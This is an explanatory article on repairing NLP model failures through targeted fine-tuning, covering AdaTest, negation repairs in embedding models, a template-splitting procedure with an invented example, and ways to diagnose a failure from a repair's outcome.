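After training on AdaTest's cases, the question model passed 11 more topics, including some it had not trained on, and no topic got worse by enough to fail. Training on CheckList's cases often made the model fail other topics. AdaTest's advantage could come partly from GPT-3's more varied sentences, but models trained only on the first round of AdaTest's cases also tended to fail topics they had passed before, so the repeated testing seems to matter too.

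The results have limits. A topic whose failure rate rises from 2% to 19% does not count as broken. The small loss on Quora questions was statistically significant and means about a tenth more errors. An accuracy of 53.8% on PAWS is still poor for a yes/no task. AdaTest received several rounds of human attention and the CheckList repair only one, so a person who wrote opposite templates after seeing the first results might have closed some of the gap.

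Ten experts also found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. In a case study, a company team spent about three hours using AdaTest to repair a model that detects tasks in emails. The model's F1 scores on two new datasets rose from 51.4 and 54.4 to 77.3 and 76.5, compared with about 66 on both after the team's earlier repair with GPT-3.

### Negation repairs in 2025 and 2026

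Recent work on embedding models shows the same danger on a larger scale. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) compares two repairs of the same model, MPNet. The first, by other researchers, used about 80,000 sentence pairs, mostly with a simple "not" added to the verb. The second used GPT-3.5 to express negation in four ways. For example, a flying plane became one that is "not flying", "no plane", a "non-flying" plane or a "grounded" one. The second repair also included hedged sentences, with words such as "probably", as examples that should stay close to the original. Higher scores are better.

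| Benchmark | MPNet | Simple negation | Varied negation and hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot: similarity of negated sentences | 34.91 | 69.44 | 55.68 |
| NevIR: searches that differ in a negation | 8.10 | 18.08 | 40.56 |
| ExcluIR: searches that exclude something | 69.29 | 46.76 | 73.09 |
| Ordinary search | 43.10 | 36.12 | 35.75 |
| Ordinary sentence similarity | 80.28 | 77.58 | 77.49 |

The simple repair did best on Cannot, whose training portion it had used, and made the model much worse at searches that exclude something. The varied repair improved all three negation scores. Truong and colleagues say their model remains competitive on general tasks, and that is fair for the average over 56 datasets, which fell from 58.79 to 57.14. But both repairs lowered ordinary search scores by about seven points, a loss that would outweigh the gains for most search engines.

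Other studies report different side effects from repairs. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) also found that training on synthetic negation harmed ordinary search. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) found gains on the negated examples in general benchmarks and, at worst, negligible losses. *RESCUE* (2026), a method for repairing language models, kept an average of 99.4% of the original performance on unrelated benchmarks across 20 repairs. The average can be high even if one repair causes a large loss, so a developer still has to check each one.

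A repair can work better when its examples differ from the failures. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) trained models to predict whether the next sentence contains a negation, then tested them on reading questions that depend on negation. On questions involving single-word negations such as "not", a RoBERTa model improved from 57.2% to 70.7% after training on negating prefixes and suffixes, as in "uncomfortable", but only to 67.5% after training on single-word negations.

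Much of the improvement may have nothing to do with negation. As a control, Tan and Blanco trained the models on a similar task using only sentences without negation. They conclude that this made performance worse, and it did for three of the four models on these questions, but RoBERTa's overall accuracy rose from 54.1% to 63.9%. The best negation training raised it to 68.0%, so about ten of the 14 points could be gained without any negation examples. A developer should run a similar control before crediting a gain to the repair data.

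### A procedure with an example

A repair needs two sets of templates, one for training and one for checking. The steps are:

1. Write templates for several sentence structures, each with a partner that has the opposite answer.
2. Assign whole structures to the repair set or the check set, keeping partners together.
3. Measure the failure rate on each template and the accuracy on ordinary held-out data.
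4. Train on the repair set mixed with ordinary training data, using several random seeds.
5. Repeat all the measurements.

Dividing the filled-in cases at random instead would put every structure in both sets.

Suppose a classifier misclassifies criticism that a later phrase takes back. The developer first trains it only on sentences it got wrong, of the form "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". For a second repair, the developer starts again from the original model and adds the opposite sentences and ordinary reviews to the training data. The failure rates below are invented.

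| Cases | Right answer | Before | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Not negative | 85% | 1% | 3% |
| Opposite: "I thought the plane would be great, but it wasn't." | Negative | 10% | 94% | 4% |
| Check: "Everyone said the food was awful. They were mistaken." | Not negative | 80% | 72% | 35% |
| Opposite: "Everyone said the food was great. They were mistaken." | Negative | 15% | 25% | 20% |
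| Ordinary reviews | As labelled | 8% | 12% | 8% |

The first repair only switches the classifier's usual answer from negative to positive. The results look excellent on the sentences that prompted the repair, but the failure rates for those sentences and their opposites add up to 95% both before and after, so the classifier still ignores the adjective. The second repair lowers the sum to 7% for these sentences and from 95% to 55% for the check sentences. Some of what the classifier learned therefore carries over to a new structure, but much less than the results on the repair sentences suggest.

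The developer planned the second repair after seeing how the first did on the check set, so that set is no longer a fully independent test. A final measurement needs structures that nobody has used to choose between repairs.

### What the outcome says about the original failure

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used small repairs to diagnose failures. They worked with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found three outcomes:

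- **The failures disappear and ordinary accuracy holds.** One model had trouble when the meaningless phrase "and false is not true" followed a sentence. A hundred examples closed over 90% of the gap between its ordinary accuracy and its accuracy on these sentences. The original training data probably lacked such cases.
- **Nothing changes.** Training on misspelt sentences hardly helped, even for a version of the model that read individual letters. This points to a weakness in the model.
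- **The failures disappear but ordinary accuracy falls.** A hundred examples also closed the gap on number problems, but the model is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few. Three simple rules could solve more than 80% of the test. For example, 95% of the cases with "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence had the same label.

The first diagnosis can be trusted only if the repair also works on new structures. A model could pass the "false is not true" test by learning to ignore that phrase. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) therefore varied the training and test sentences separately. Their BERT model needed many complex sentences to learn that "I baked him a cake" means the same as "I baked a cake for him". On number problems, it did not generalize to different ranges of numbers, a failure that a test within one range could have missed.

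If a repair also works on new sentence structures, that suggests the model could handle the construction but had seen too few examples. If it works only on the templates used for the repair, the cause remains unclear, because the repair data may have been too narrow to teach the skill. The developer can add structures and try again before concluding that the model is at fault. If accuracy on ordinary data falls, the developer can compare that data's labels with the suite's before changing the training method. A suite that labels "accredited photographer" and "photographer" as different will conflict with ordinary data whose annotators accepted looser matches, and more training cannot make the model match both sets of labels.
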